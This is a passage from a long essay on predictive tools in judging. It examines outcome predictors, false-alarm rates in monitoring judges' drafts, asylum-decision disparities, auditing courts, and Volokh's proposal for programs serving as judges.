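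A model can be much better at predicting one outcome than another. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, tested a standard kind of model on claims before the European Court of Human Rights. It reached an F1 score of 75.06 out of 100 in predicting which claims the court upheld, but at best 10.09 for those it rejected, slightly below the 11.12 for random guessing. A shortage of examples does not explain the gap, because the data for Article 13, on the right to an effective remedy, contained more rejected claims than successful ones, and the standard models still predicted no rejections correctly.

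They suspect that rejections are harder because the court often rejects a claim by finding a relevant difference from an earlier case that looks similar. In one case, German authorities had taken children into foster care because their religious parents caned them. The facts superficially resembled an earlier case, won by the claimant, that also involved religion and alleged violence in the family. A human lawyer could easily tell the two apart, but the best standard models got the outcome wrong. A judge about to reject a claim would learn little from a mismatch with such a model's prediction.

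Many programs also give a probability for each case, calculated from that case's features. Bex and Prakken write this as Pr(X | F), where F stands for the features. It is more specific than a score for the whole test set, but they argue that it may have little to do with whether the prediction is right. A program can give a wrong prediction a high probability, and it may over- or underestimate probabilities because that improves its classification score. A judge with no training in statistics would also find the number hard to interpret.

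Researchers can check whether a program's confidence is justified by counting how many of the forecasts it made with more than 90% confidence were correct. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) did this with a sample of 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. Each time someone filed a document, the model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on the record at that point, including how similar earlier cases had ended. When tested on the most recent fifth of the cases, it was right in 61% of its forecasts overall. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95–97% of the time.

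This is good evidence that a predictor can separate many clear cases from hard ones, contrary to the assumption in Bex and Prakken's example. The 95–97% is still a frequency for a class of cases, and a judge with the file will have information the model lacks. Some cases may also be predictable for reasons that have little to do with their legal merits. The model used the past win rates of the law firms and the judge. Lera and colleagues note that routine, low-value claims dominate the state courts, and that companies often bring them against people without lawyers. If such defendants nearly always lose, the model could give a loss a very high probability even for a defendant with a good defence.

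### The comparison with cancer detection

Bex and Prakken last consider the objection that a program need not be perfect as long as it does better than people. Its supporters point to medicine, where it is widely accepted that a cancer specialist should consult a program that has proved better than doctors at recognising skin cancer. Bex and Prakken answer that the specialist and the program do the same task, and that examining the cells under a microscope will show which was right. A judge and an outcome predictor do different tasks, because the judge decides the case and the predictor forecasts the decision, so it is meaningless to say that the predictor performs better than the judge.

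In Bex and Prakken's words, "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision." Suppose courts have for years miscounted the time limit for a certain kind of appeal. A program trained on their decisions would learn the mistake and score well on a test set that contains it. A judge who then read the statute correctly would get an alarm, while colleagues who repeated the mistake would not. Comparing predictions with reversals on appeal would help somewhat, but appeal rulings are also made by judges and can be wrong.

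In the ethics section of their 2022 paper, Valvoda and colleagues also reject the medical comparison, but for a different reason. They argue that a tumour is either there or not, while a breach of the law is different because law is a human construct and judges can "shift the truth". This is hard to reconcile with Bex and Prakken's argument, which depends on some decisions being legally incorrect whatever the judge thought. Hart's comparison with a scorer, whose ruling is final but can still be mistaken, fits Bex and Prakken's argument better.

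Bex and Prakken's reply works against anyone who wants the program to replace or overrule judges. A program that only monitors drafts is much easier to defend, because its defenders need to show only that a judge's slips are more common where the draft and the prediction differ than where they agree. They don't have to show that the program is better at judging. How useful its warnings are then depends on how many of them are false.

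### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a judge drafts decisions in 1,000 cases, each with two possible outcomes, and then compares each draft with a tool's prediction. The tool correctly predicts what the judge's colleagues would decide in all 600 clear cases and in half of the 400 hard ones, so its accuracy is (600 + 200) / 1,000, or 80%. The judge decides as colleagues would, except for slips in 2% of the clear cases, such as overlooking a document. The tool raises an alarm whenever the draft and the prediction differ.

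| | Cases | Tool matches colleagues | Judge's slips | Alarms that mark a slip | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 600 | 600 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Hard cases | 400 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 12 | 12 | 200 |

Of the 212 alarms, 12 mark slips, which is 5.7% or about one in 18. The tool is right in so few disagreements because the judge is far more reliable than the tool, so most disagreements come from the tool's errors. A judge who has heard that the tool is 80% accurate might wrongly assume that it is right in four out of five disagreements.

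The alarms would be useless in the hard cases even if the judge made slips there. Suppose the judge slips in 10% of them, or 40 cases. The tool matches colleagues only half the time, so it raises an alarm for 20 of the 40 slips and for 180 of the 360 sound decisions. One in ten of these alarms marks a slip, the same rate as among all the hard cases, so the judge could do as well by choosing which files to reread at random.

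Across all 1,000 cases, though, the original example gives the monitor some support. The chance that a draft contains a slip is 1.2% before the check, 5.7% if there is an alarm, and zero if there isn't. The 212 files with alarms include all 12 slips, whereas 212 files chosen at random would include only two or three on average.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the tool never fails in a clear case. If the tool matched colleagues in 95% of clear cases, it would raise about 241 alarms, and only about 11 of them would mark slips.

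### Whether a second look is cheap

A defender of the monitor can reply that rereading a file takes little time. At 20 minutes each, the 212 alarms in the example would take about 71 hours, or roughly six hours for each slip found. That seems a reasonable amount of time when a slip could deprive someone of their home or their freedom.

Bex and Prakken's argument suggests an answer, which is that the judge finds any mistake by going through the facts and the law again. The alarm does not identify the mistake, and the judge could do the same review without any prediction.

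This is true of the correction, but the alarm also helps the judge choose which files to reread. A judge who hasn't noticed a slip has no particular reason to return to the file, and rereading all 1,000 would take over 330 hours. Bex and Prakken say that a judge who has thought about a case can ignore the prediction. That is right if the judge has taken in everything relevant, but the monitor is meant for judges who have missed something.

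Let K stand for what the judge has learned about the case. In Bex and Prakken's notation, their reference class argument shows that Pr(X | "X", K) may be very different from Pr(X | "X"), so the judge should not adopt the figure from the test set. To show that the prediction is useless, they would also need to show that Pr(X | "X", K) equals Pr(X | K), meaning that the prediction adds nothing to what the judge has learned. The two probabilities can differ if the judge has missed a page of the file that the program has processed. The argument therefore rules out treating the prediction as the normal decision, but it does not justify their broader conclusion that predictors without legal explanations give judges no useful information.

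False alarms take time and may also make a judge doubt a sound decision. The 200 false alarms in the example all concern hard cases, where the judge has no plain error to find. Suppose the judge corrects all 12 slips but also switches to the predicted outcome in more than 12 (6%) of the 200 hard cases. The check then creates more departures from what colleagues would decide than it removes. A judge who switches because of the prediction is deferring to it, although the system was only supposed to prompt a second look. Bex and Prakken warn that such predictors may mislead judges and cause "intellectual laziness".

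Developers could cut false alarms by having the tool raise an alarm only when it is very confident. Suppose, using figures like those of Lera and colleagues, that it is more than 90% confident in 500 cases and matches the judge's colleagues in 96% of them, while the judge slips in 2%. It would then raise about 29 alarms, of which about ten would mark slips. That is one in three, far better than one in 18. In a companion paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2021), Bex and Prakken accept that predictors might reduce errors in the long run, but they distinguish this from doing justice in each case.

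### Unusual decisions in a Texas court

These calculations assume that judges slip at a certain rate and that a program can detect the slips. A study of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, gives some idea of what such a program would flag in a real court. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Eric Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates on whether to release a defendant on a personal bond, which requires no cash payment, or to set a cash bail amount. They modelled each magistrate separately with small decision trees, the kind of model that the Supreme Court predictor combines. Because many trees can fit the same decisions almost equally well, they generated the whole set of good trees for each magistrate and identified the decisions that none of those trees predicted correctly.

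About 18% of all decisions were of this kind, and the share ranged from 2% to 33% across individual magistrates. These decisions did not fit the magistrate's own pattern, so a monitor that compared judges with their past decisions would probably have flagged many of them. The researchers read the records of 100 and traced every one to an error in a form, to missing information about charges or custody outside the county, or to case details that were not in the data.

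Three cases support Bex and Prakken's point that the judge usually knows more than the program. In one, a defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere. The magistrate knew this and released him on a personal bond, but the county's data did not show it. In the other two, the defendants faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member. The one who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle got a personal bond, while the one who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child did not. The data recorded the type of offence but not how violent it was.

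If one in 18 of the flagged decisions had been a slip, as in the worked example, the 100 records should have contained five or six. The researchers found no lapses of judgment, but they relied on the magistrates' written reasons, and a magistrate who overlooks a fact will not mention it there. Some of the form errors were also real mistakes. On one form, someone had ticked boxes for two kinds of bond that a defendant cannot receive together. A monitor could have caught that, but so could a simple rule in the form that blocks ticking both.

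A magistrate's usual pattern can also be a poor standard. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, the 15 most predictive variables included whether the defendant was African American. This does not prove that race influenced their decisions, because race may be linked to facts missing from the data. But a monitor trained on all the recorded variables could flag a magistrate's decision for departing from such a pattern, even if the decision was an improvement.

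Comparing judges with their colleagues was harder still. Manchanda and colleagues found that the same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The true figures may be higher, since cases that look alike in the data can differ in ways the magistrates knew about. But if the 55% is roughly right, there is often no answer to what an arbitrary competent judge would decide, so predicting that decision gives a judge little to check a draft against.

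The Harris County researchers studied past decisions and did not show magistrates any alarms, so we cannot tell from their study how judges would respond to them. Prakken complains that research on outcome predictors concentrates on the programs' performance and hardly tests whether they help their intended users. He contrasts it with older work on Tessec, a rule-based system for administrative decisions. Researchers found errors in 34 of 50 cases before Tessec was introduced and in 18 of 50 afterwards. To test a monitor in a similar way, researchers could have judges write their drafts first, show predictions to only some of them, and have independent lawyers assess the final decisions without knowing which judges had seen a prediction.

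The case for a monitor is also weaker if the judge has to answer every alarm. A judge who checks privately can dismiss a false alarm after a quick look at the file. If the judge in the worked example had to explain each mismatch, she would have to justify 200 sound decisions in hard cases. Deviation warnings in some Chinese courts work in close to this way. A judge who followed the tool would have nothing to explain, even in the 200 hard cases where it was wrong.

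## Predicting asylum decisions: consistency, bias and error rates

People who want judges to use predictions can reply that judges without software are inconsistent too. American asylum cases are their best-known evidence. An applicant must show a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. An immigration judge, who works for the Department of Justice, hears the evidence and grants or denies the claim. Courts generally assign these claims to their judges at random, so over time each judge in a court should see a similar mix of cases.

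Their grant rates nevertheless differ widely. The 2007 study *Refugee Roulette*, by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared 23 judges in Miami who had each heard at least 50 Colombian applicants. One granted 5% of the claims and another 88%, as Auerbach and Sobel (2026) recount in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*. Without those two judges, the gap was still 71 percentage points. The table *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions*, from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, lists 34 New York judges whose denial rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 7.3% to 92.8%. If such figures show how judges treat the same kinds of case, an applicant's chances depend heavily on which judge is randomly assigned, and a tool that moved judges towards a common standard could remove some injustice.

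### What the asylum models predict

Daniel Chen, who proposed the choice monitor, has helped build several models of these courts. Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, used 492,903 hearings before 441 judges between 1981 and 2013. Their 137 features covered the case, the court, the judge's background, recent trends in decisions, the news and the weather. The case features they list include nationality, family size and whether the applicant had a lawyer, but not the evidence of persecution. Each year the model learned from all earlier cases and predicted the next twelve months. By 2013 it was right 82% of the time.

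The average over all years was lower, at 78% in Chen and Eagel's table of errors. A program that always predicted denial would have been right 75% of the time, because judges denied three quarters of the claims. Unlike that program, the model could identify grants. It found 76% of them, but only 55% of its grant predictions were correct. Some features also included information from after the decision being predicted, such as a judge's average grant rate, which counted later decisions. When Chen and Eagel removed these features, average accuracy was 79%, so they had not inflated the overall result.

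In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017), Dunn, Sagun, Chen and colleagues asked how well asylum decisions could be predicted at the time the applicant first receives notice to appear in court. They trained models on 482,000 records and tested them on another 120,500, adding information step by step.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict denial) | 65% |
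| Judge's identity | 71% |
| Judge's identity and applicant's nationality | 76% |
| Judge's identity, nationality and date of notice | 78% |
| All features | 82% |

Knowing only the judge's identity improves on the simplest rule by six points. Some of that gain reflects where the applicant lives, because judges mostly serve one court. The grant rate was 51% in New York and 23% in Florida, and the two states may receive different kinds of claim.

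### Predictability as a warning sign

Dunn and colleagues argue that early predictability can be a sign of injustice. If the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality are enough to forecast the result, the judge may be making a snap judgment that the hearing does little to change. They acknowledge that there can be innocent explanations. Nationality might properly settle a claim during a war, and a judge who almost never grants asylum is bound to be easy to predict. But some judges were much more predictable than others even though cases were randomly assigned, and these judges tended to hold fewer hearing sessions before deciding. This is consistent with snap judgments but does not prove them, since lawyers might also ask for fewer sessions before a judge known for refusals.

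In *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, Chen treats low predictability as a warning sign. He argues that it may identify cases of judicial "indifference", in which neither the facts nor the judge's leanings point strongly to one result, so irrelevant influences have more room to affect the decision. One of his examples is that asylum judges are two percentage points more likely to deny a claim if they granted the previous one.

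These arguments are compatible, because one is about judges who have made up their minds before the hearing and the other is about judges who have no strong inclination either way. But if high predictive accuracy can indicate prejudice and low accuracy indifference, accuracy alone cannot establish either. A judge may also be hard to predict because she pays close attention to testimony that no database records.

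Researchers have found judge-specific patterns in other courts too. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 civil cases in US federal district courts. They checked that the types of case each judge received were consistent with random assignment, then used the precedents judges cited in the first tenth of their cases to predict who would win the later ones. On test sets in which plaintiffs won exactly half the cases, the most confident predictions were right more than 65% of the time. For 6–8% of the judges with enough cases to test, the model beat chance by a statistically significant margin.

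Mahari and Lera conclude that a small group of judges systematically relies on "extraneous factors", though they add that their work does not prove any particular judge biased. They found that judges who often cited two 1986 Supreme Court rulings on ending cases without a trial tended to decide against civil rights plaintiffs. But these judges may simply hold a different view of the law, and even a mistaken view of the law is not an extraneous factor. Similarly, Zambrano found that models trained on one French judge's custody rulings did not transfer well to other judges. French law lists factors for these decisions without ranking them, so judges can lawfully weigh them differently.

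### How often judges disagree

Auerbach and Sobel object that a judge's grant rate does not show how often the judge disagrees with colleagues. Two judges who each grant half their cases might agree about every case or about none. A large gap between grant rates is more informative, because if one judge would grant 88% of a set of cases and another 5%, they must disagree about at least 83% of the set. But that calculation works only if the judges' cases are comparable, and Auerbach and Sobel argue that earlier studies compared judges who served in different years or received different kinds of claim.

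Auerbach and Sobel compared each judge only with colleagues in the same court who were due to sit on the day of the first hearing. They used claims filed between 2007 and 2014 by people who had applied before the government began removal proceedings. Since only one judge decides each case, they had to estimate how often judges would agree on the same case. For the 16 busiest courts, the figure lies between 63% and 88%, depending on how judges would respond to evidence missing from the database. They favour about 78%, which assumes that this evidence predicts decisions as well as the recorded facts do. Estimated agreement in New York was lower, at about 60% if the missing evidence does not help predict decisions.

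Even at 78% agreement, a randomly chosen colleague would have reached a different result in more than one case in five. Agreement on contested claims could be lower still, because Auerbach and Sobel treated every outcome other than a grant as the same. About 60% of the claims were withdrawn, abandoned or otherwise closed without a grant or denial, and their method can count two judges as agreeing on such a claim although neither would have ruled on its merits.

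In *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) reached a much harsher conclusion from nearly six million immigration proceedings. They report that the political climate and differences between judges explain 58.54% of the variation in decisions, and infer that outcomes depend mostly on these factors rather than on the merits of each case. That inference goes too far, because they had no data on the merits. Judges do disagree, but probably less than the most quoted figures suggest.

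### Three meanings of consistency

Whether predictions could help depends on what a court means by consistency. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, begin with the idea that different judges should decide the same case the same way. A court could guarantee this by requiring every judge to follow the same program. Bex and Prakken reject this, partly because nobody knows whether all the decisions in the training data were correct. If judges only have to consider the prediction, consistency is no longer guaranteed and the reference class problem returns.

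A program could expose disagreement between asylum judges if someone entered the same case under each judge's name and compared the forecasts. But if it predicts a 20% chance of a grant under one judge and 80% under another, the forecasts don't show which judge is applying the law correctly, and the law doesn't support using the 50% average as a compromise.

A more demanding aim is to decide similar cases alike. If every judge granted the claims with even file numbers and denied the rest, they would agree on every case but treat similar applicants differently. To help judges decide similar cases alike, a program has to group cases as a lawyer would. Bex and Prakken warn that a text-based program can miss a small difference in wording that matters a great deal in law, or separate two cases because of a difference that does not matter.

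The asylum models give two applicants with the same recorded details the same forecast, even if only one has medical evidence of torture. They can also give applicants with identical evidence different forecasts because of how the judge ruled in the previous five cases. The forecast doesn't show the judge any similar case to compare.

Bex and Prakken add that, for both of these aims, anyone who claims that software improves consistency must compare it with how judges perform now. They see no reason to assume that judges without such software are less consistent. The asylum studies provide half of that comparison because they measure how much judges currently differ, but none tested whether judges who see predictions differ less.

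Predictability can also mean what a gambler wants from it, to win as many bets as possible over time. A gambler who knows only the forecast and the program's record is right to rely on them. A legal clinic with more applicants than it can represent is in a similar position, and Dunn and colleagues suggest that clinics use their model to estimate a person's chances before giving any help. A judge knows more than the forecast and the record, but a court system could still adopt the gambler's reasoning as policy.

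### Fewer errors or justice in each case

Giovanni Sartor, a legal scholar, suggested to Bex and Prakken that if research showed judges make fewer mistakes on average when they always follow a program than when they study every detail of a case, it would seem rational to follow the program. Bex and Prakken answer that this depends on the aim of judging. They see no objection in principle to relying on predictions if the aim is to minimise wrong decisions in the long run and relying on them demonstrably lowers the error rate. But if the aim is to do justice in each case, they consider predictions irrelevant to the judge.

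Bex and Prakken compare the court to a bank. A bank wants to limit its losses over thousands of loans, so it can rationally rely on repayment rates for types of customer, even if this means refusing some people who would have repaid. The customer wants the bank to look at her own circumstances. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) criticises judging people by type, which Bex and Prakken call "bucketing", because it can be profitable overall and still unjust to individuals. Bex and Prakken regard the court's choice between these two aims as a matter of legal policy.

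The analogy is a little unfair to the error-minimising court, because the bank is protecting its own profit, whereas the court would be trying to give more people what the law owes them. In an invented example, judges working alone decide 100 of 1,000 cases wrongly, and a program would decide 80 wrongly. Following the program would correct 70 of the judges' mistakes but introduce 50 new ones. A defender of the program can argue that any litigant who did not yet know the details of her case would prefer an 8% risk of a wrong decision to a 10% risk.

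One of the 50 people who lose out could answer that the judge saw the evidence that should have won her case and had to disregard it. Her complaint is partly about how the court treated her, and fewer mistakes on average would not resolve it. But the 70 people the policy helps also have a claim to individual justice. The choice is therefore harder than the bank analogy suggests. It depends on whether a litigant has a right to a judge who acts on the particulars of her case, even when this leads to more mistakes overall.

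Bex and Prakken think the policy would face serious practical obstacles. Building a program that provably reduces errors may require major technical advances. Judges who always followed its predictions would be ignoring the particulars of each case, which would very likely break current procedural rules. Letting judges weigh the prediction together with the particulars would avoid that problem, but nobody has shown how to do this, and doing so might undo the reduction in errors. If the program were opaque, judges also couldn't give the reasons the law requires.

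Language models that can process a whole case file may weaken the technical obstacle, but proving that errors have fallen remains difficult because researchers can't count mistakes without knowing the right answers. Raman and colleagues found no objectively "correct" asylum decisions to use as a standard, so they measured how often judges agreed with each other. Later events don't show whether a decision was correct either, since a person can have a well-founded fear of persecution and still return home unharmed. That leaves blind review by independent lawyers, which would be slow, and the lawyers would sometimes disagree.

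### When every judge follows the program

Test accuracy would be useless for monitoring a court that always followed its program's predictions. Bex and Prakken point out that accuracy would rise to 100%, because every decision would match its prediction. The predicted decision would also tend to become the legally correct one, even if nobody could justify it.

Suppose the law protects people threatened by private militias, but most judges have wrongly read it as covering only threats from governments. Of 100 new cases, ten are valid militia claims. Judges working alone accept four of the ten and decide the other 90 cases correctly. The program learned from older decisions, so it predicts rejection in all ten militia cases, and it predicts the correct result in 74 of the other 90.

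| Out of 100 cases | Judges decide for themselves | Judges always follow the program |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that match the decision | 80 | 100 |
| Legally correct decisions | 94 | 74 |
| Valid militia claims accepted (out of 10) | 4 | 0 |

The program's measured accuracy rises from 80% to 100% while the number of correct decisions falls by 20. If developers then retrain it on the new decisions, it learns from its own output. Judges no longer make the four correct militia rulings, which might have persuaded other judges. An appeal court or a new statute could still correct the mistake, but the appeal judges would have to be free to depart from the program. Even then, the program might keep predicting rejections until its developers had enough new rulings to retrain it.

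A weaker version of this problem arises whenever judges give predictions some weight. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2020), in *The Danger of Reverse-Engineering of Automated Judicial Decision-Making Systems*, call it "status quo bias". A system that learns from old cases reflects how courts decided them, and it cannot work out how the law should change to deal with something new, such as email. Changing events may also have caused errors in Chen and Eagel's model. Many of its errors in the early 2000s concerned one nationality in one court, and Chen and Eagel suggest that the Second Congo War, which their features did not capture, may be the reason.

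Medvedeva and colleagues also describe a risk that increases as a system becomes more consistent. They imagine a fully automated criminal court and a prosecutor's office that has learned to reproduce its decisions with 99% accuracy. Before each trial, the office tests different ways of presenting the facts on its copy of the system, chooses one that wins, and drops the case if none does. It then wins 99% of its trials. A large law firm could do the same for violent criminals or corrupt politicians.

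Disclosing how a prediction system works, as critics of opaque software often want courts to do, also helps people manipulate it. Even without disclosure, people with enough examples could copy a consistent system. Medvedeva and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers already try to anticipate judges and that judges already follow old precedents, but they argue that automation amplifies both problems. A human judge can at least notice a selective account and ask a question the lawyers have not rehearsed. In asylum cases, the government appears in every hearing and would probably have far more opportunity to study a system than an applicant who appears once. Medvedeva and colleagues limit their objection to high-stakes cases and accept that automation may suit some minor claims.

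### Auditing a court and advising a judge

These objections apply much less to studying a court's decisions afterwards. Bex and Prakken limit their conclusions to predictors that inform judges in particular cases, and accept that such programs may help judges and researchers detect bias in a series of cases. An audit examines the series, so a frequency is the right kind of evidence. It can help show whether a judge refuses Chinese applicants more often than colleagues with similar cases do, though not whether the next Chinese applicant qualifies for asylum.

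Features that should never affect a judgment can also be useful in an audit. If information about the weather or the previous case improves a forecast, the court has a reason to investigate. In a tool that advises judges, the same feature would carry the improper influence into new decisions.

The audit should compare judges who could have received the same cases, as Auerbach and Sobel did. They found six clear outliers among the 20 New York judges with the most cases. Someone would have to read those judges' files to find out why they differ, because the outliers may be right and their colleagues wrong. Auerbach and Sobel also note that comparing judges with their peers can't detect discrimination if they all discriminate in the same way.

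An audit tool can easily become a source of advice. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a judge could enter her identity and basic information about a case, and see how likely she is to grant asylum, given her past behaviour. She may learn something about her habits if the case is closed, but if she has not yet decided it, she is receiving a prediction in a live case, with all the difficulties that involves.

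Even audits of closed cases can threaten judicial independence if judges expect to be penalized for standing out. France has banned the profiling of individual judges. To avoid this pressure on judges, a court could keep audit results out of pending cases and promotion decisions, and treat an unusual pattern only as a reason to read the files.

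## Golumbia and Volokh: whether a judge has to be human

Most of Bex and Prakken's objections concern programs that forecast a result without giving legal reasons for it. Many of these objections would not apply to a program that wrote sound judgments. David Golumbia and the American law professor Eugene Volokh disagree about whether anything would still be lost if such a program decided a case instead of a human.

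Golumbia's chapter *Judging Like a Machine* appeared in 2015 in the collection *Postdigital Aesthetics*. Medvedeva and McBride cite it for their principle of human responsibility but do not explain his reasoning. Other writers have made arguments that would support the same conclusion.

A judge who signs a copied prediction still has to answer for it afterwards, but is not responsible in the fuller sense of having weighed the case and decided it themselves. If responsibility only meant answering for a decision afterwards, a court could let a program decide and appoint someone to take the blame.

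Frank Pasquale, co-author of the black-box critique of outcome predictors, asks more of judges in a 2019 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He argues that courts owe litigants a hearing before someone who can understand from experience what prison or the loss of benefits is like. He cites *Morgan v. United States*, a Supreme Court case on administrative hearings, for the principle that whoever hears a case must also decide it. He also repeats a warning from Joanna Bryson and two colleagues that companies could use robots with legal personality as "liability shields", shifting the blame to a machine that nobody can really punish.

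### Volokh's test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) thinks we should assess a judge by the quality of the judgments. He imagines a program that regularly writes better legal briefs than human lawyers do. The same technology could then write judicial opinions. If these persuade expert readers at least as often as human judges' opinions do, he argues, we should in principle accept the program as a judge. This was a thought experiment in 2019, but language models now write fluent legal argument and researchers have begun to test them as judges.

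Volokh calls his method the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program competes with, say, ten people on ten tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing who produced which. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human competitor. The standard is higher for more demanding jobs, so a program meant for the US Supreme Court has to match experienced appeal judges.

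On questions of law, the experts, who might be retired judges, ask whether each opinion persuades them that its result is right, not just whether it is well written. Volokh prefers this question to asking which opinion is correct, because lawyers disagree about which answer is correct, and one lawyer may find several defensible.

He also sketches how the program might choose a result. For each possible result r, it writes the most persuasive opinion it can, M(r), and estimates how persuasive readers would find it, P(M(r)). It then adopts the result a if there is no other result b for which

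P(M(b)) > P(M(a))

Suppose a program estimates that its best opinion for a tenant would persuade 70% of expert readers, and its best opinion for the landlord 55%. It decides for the tenant and publishes the first opinion. The program is predicting whether readers will accept an argument, whereas an outcome predictor forecasts what a court will do.

Questions of fact need a different test, since a persuasive account of events can be false. Volokh would give the program and the human judges witness recordings, documents and forensic evidence from cases in which the organisers know the truth, for example because decisive evidence turned up later. Whoever finds the truth most often wins.

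Volokh would introduce the technology in steps, having a program first translate in court, then write briefs, then draft opinions for a judge to edit. If judges almost never had to correct its drafts, the court could promote it to judge, much as a law firm makes a trusted associate a partner. He calls this a switch from "retail" to "wholesale" evaluation, because the firm stops reviewing each piece of work and relies on its overall opinion of the associate.

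Bex and Prakken could accept the drafting stage, where the judge still assesses the program's legal reasons, but not promotion, where the program's record becomes the reason for accepting decisions that no human has examined. Volokh can answer that we trust human judges on their record too. We do appoint them on their record, but they still have to think about each case, and the dispute is over whether a program does anything equivalent.

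### The conditions

Volokh's program would have to explain its decisions in writing, and explain more than human judges, who often rule on motions in a single line. This is because people may trust a human judge's character or oath, but could trust a program only for its reasons. Volokh also reads the US Constitution as requiring human judges, so the country would have to amend it before a program could serve as one. Before that, businesses could try the programs in private arbitration, where both sides agree to accept the result.

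A program would be easier to test for prejudice than a human judge. An examiner could submit the same case twice, changing only a witness's race or sex, and clear the first version from the program's memory before submitting the second, whereas a human judge would remember the first.

Volokh's greatest practical worry is security. Criminals can bribe or threaten a human judge, but one program might decide a large share of a country's cases, so attackers could gain far more by corrupting it. It might also have unexpected faults, such as letting a particular phrase in a brief swing the result. Publishing the program would let campaigners check it for bias, but it would also help rich litigants manipulate it, as Medvedeva and colleagues' imaginary prosecutor does. As one safeguard, Volokh suggests having several independently written programs vote on questions of fact. He considers these dangers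 serious but not a permanent bar, and better engineering could plausibly reduce all of them.

### What a persuaded panel shows

One weakness of the persuasion test is that a good advocate can argue either side. Better engineering would not fix this and might make it worse. Suppose 70% of the experts who read only the program's opinion for the tenant agree with it, and 65% of a similar group who read only its opinion for the landlord agree with that one. Then at least 35% of such experts would accept whichever result they were shown. As the program gets better at writing, this share grows, and the program's score becomes weaker evidence about the law.

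Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation by trained persuaders. But those persuaders were human lawyers, and the experience may protect judges less against a program that developers have optimised to persuade readers like them. A better safeguard would be to show each expert the strongest opinion for each side and ask which is right. This would also put the experts closer to the position of a judge who has heard both parties.

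Even a careful panel can be wrong, as Volokh concedes for arguments about the future effects of a new legal rule, where a program might succeed only because the evaluators have poor foresight. More generally, Hart's scorer can be wrong even if everyone watching agrees with the score. Volokh can accept this too, because he is proposing a way to select judges, and the usual ways of selecting human ones are hardly more rigorous. He suggests in a footnote that testing human candidates similarly might be better, though social convention generally prevents it.

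The test is a reasonable way to compare written opinions if the experts see both sides. Its critics argue that a program could pass it and still be unfit to judge.

### Judges who make law

Volokh holds that a program that decides cases would not be much harder to build than one that writes briefs. Valvoda and colleagues think the two jobs differ in kind. They consider the lawyer's work the better candidate for automation because a lawyer succeeds by convincing judges and other lawyers, which is fairly easy to measure. A common law judge makes rules that bind people who were never in the courtroom, and the ability to persuade readers is a poor measure of whether someone should have that power.

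They write that the technology could make legal help faster and cheaper, so refusing to use it in law could be a moral failure, like withholding a new medical treatment. They separate the problems that technical progress might solve from those that would remain even if programs matched human ability.

The technical problems they identify are that programs lack the social intuition a trial requires, cannot make the controversial moral and political choices involved in developing the law, and cannot justify decisions to the public. Language models that write reasoned opinions have already partly solved the third problem, at least in theory. A program that passed Volokh's test on difficult appeals would have gone a long way towards solving the second.

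Morison and Harkens (2019) doubt that the gap in social understanding is technical. They see law as a social activity and argue that it involves conflicts outside the scope of algorithms, however well they calculate. This is plausible for a trial, where people meet and test each other's accounts. It is harder to defend for a written appeal if experts can't tell the program's opinions from a judge's, because the critic then has to identify what is missing.

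Valvoda and colleagues say automation carries unavoidable risks: it could centralise power, make the legal system more brittle and weaken the accountability of policymakers. England had 3,174 judicial posts, according to the 2020 figures they cite. If one program did most of that work, whoever chose or trained it would influence more cases than any senior judge does now. A mistaken reading of a statute would affect every court at once, as in the militia claims example. Running several programs would help only if they didn't share mistakes, which is doubtful if they were trained on the same judgments.

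On accountability, Valvoda and colleagues argue that lawmakers must answer to the people they govern and should live under their own rules, so that they "feel the sting" of unfair ones and see how the rules work in practice. Both principles apply to judges who make law. A program can't be voted out in any sense that would matter to it, and it never has to obey its own precedents as a tenant, driver or employee.

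Volokh would place accountability with the people who choose the program. Politicians, or experts elected for the purpose, could test rival programs on controversial cases and pick the one whose opinions they found most convincing. They could replace it every three years, as people replace computers. For questions that a society wants humans to decide, such as abortion or gun rights, he suggests a "Highest Constitutional Council" of people chosen for their wisdom and moral qualities, with the power to review the program's rulings. The program would still do about 90% of the Chief Justice's job.

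This makes someone answerable for the law the program makes, but it puts judicial independence at risk. A government with an interest in a dispute could test rival programs on the facts and install the one that gave the answer it wanted. Volokh sees little need for life tenure because a program would not bend its rulings to keep its post. But tenure also stops a government from removing a judge whose rulings it dislikes, which matters even if the judge does not fear removal.

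Volokh observes that what people say before they become judges is often a poor guide to their later views, because the office can, and probably should, change them. That unpredictability gives litigants some protection from the government that appointed the judge. A program that politicians can test in advance offers much less of that protection. As remedies, Volokh suggests that the program could refuse to answer questions about future cases and that the people who select it could serve staggered eighteen-year terms. But the selectors would then hold the power that needs protecting, so they would need the guarantees of independence that judges have today.

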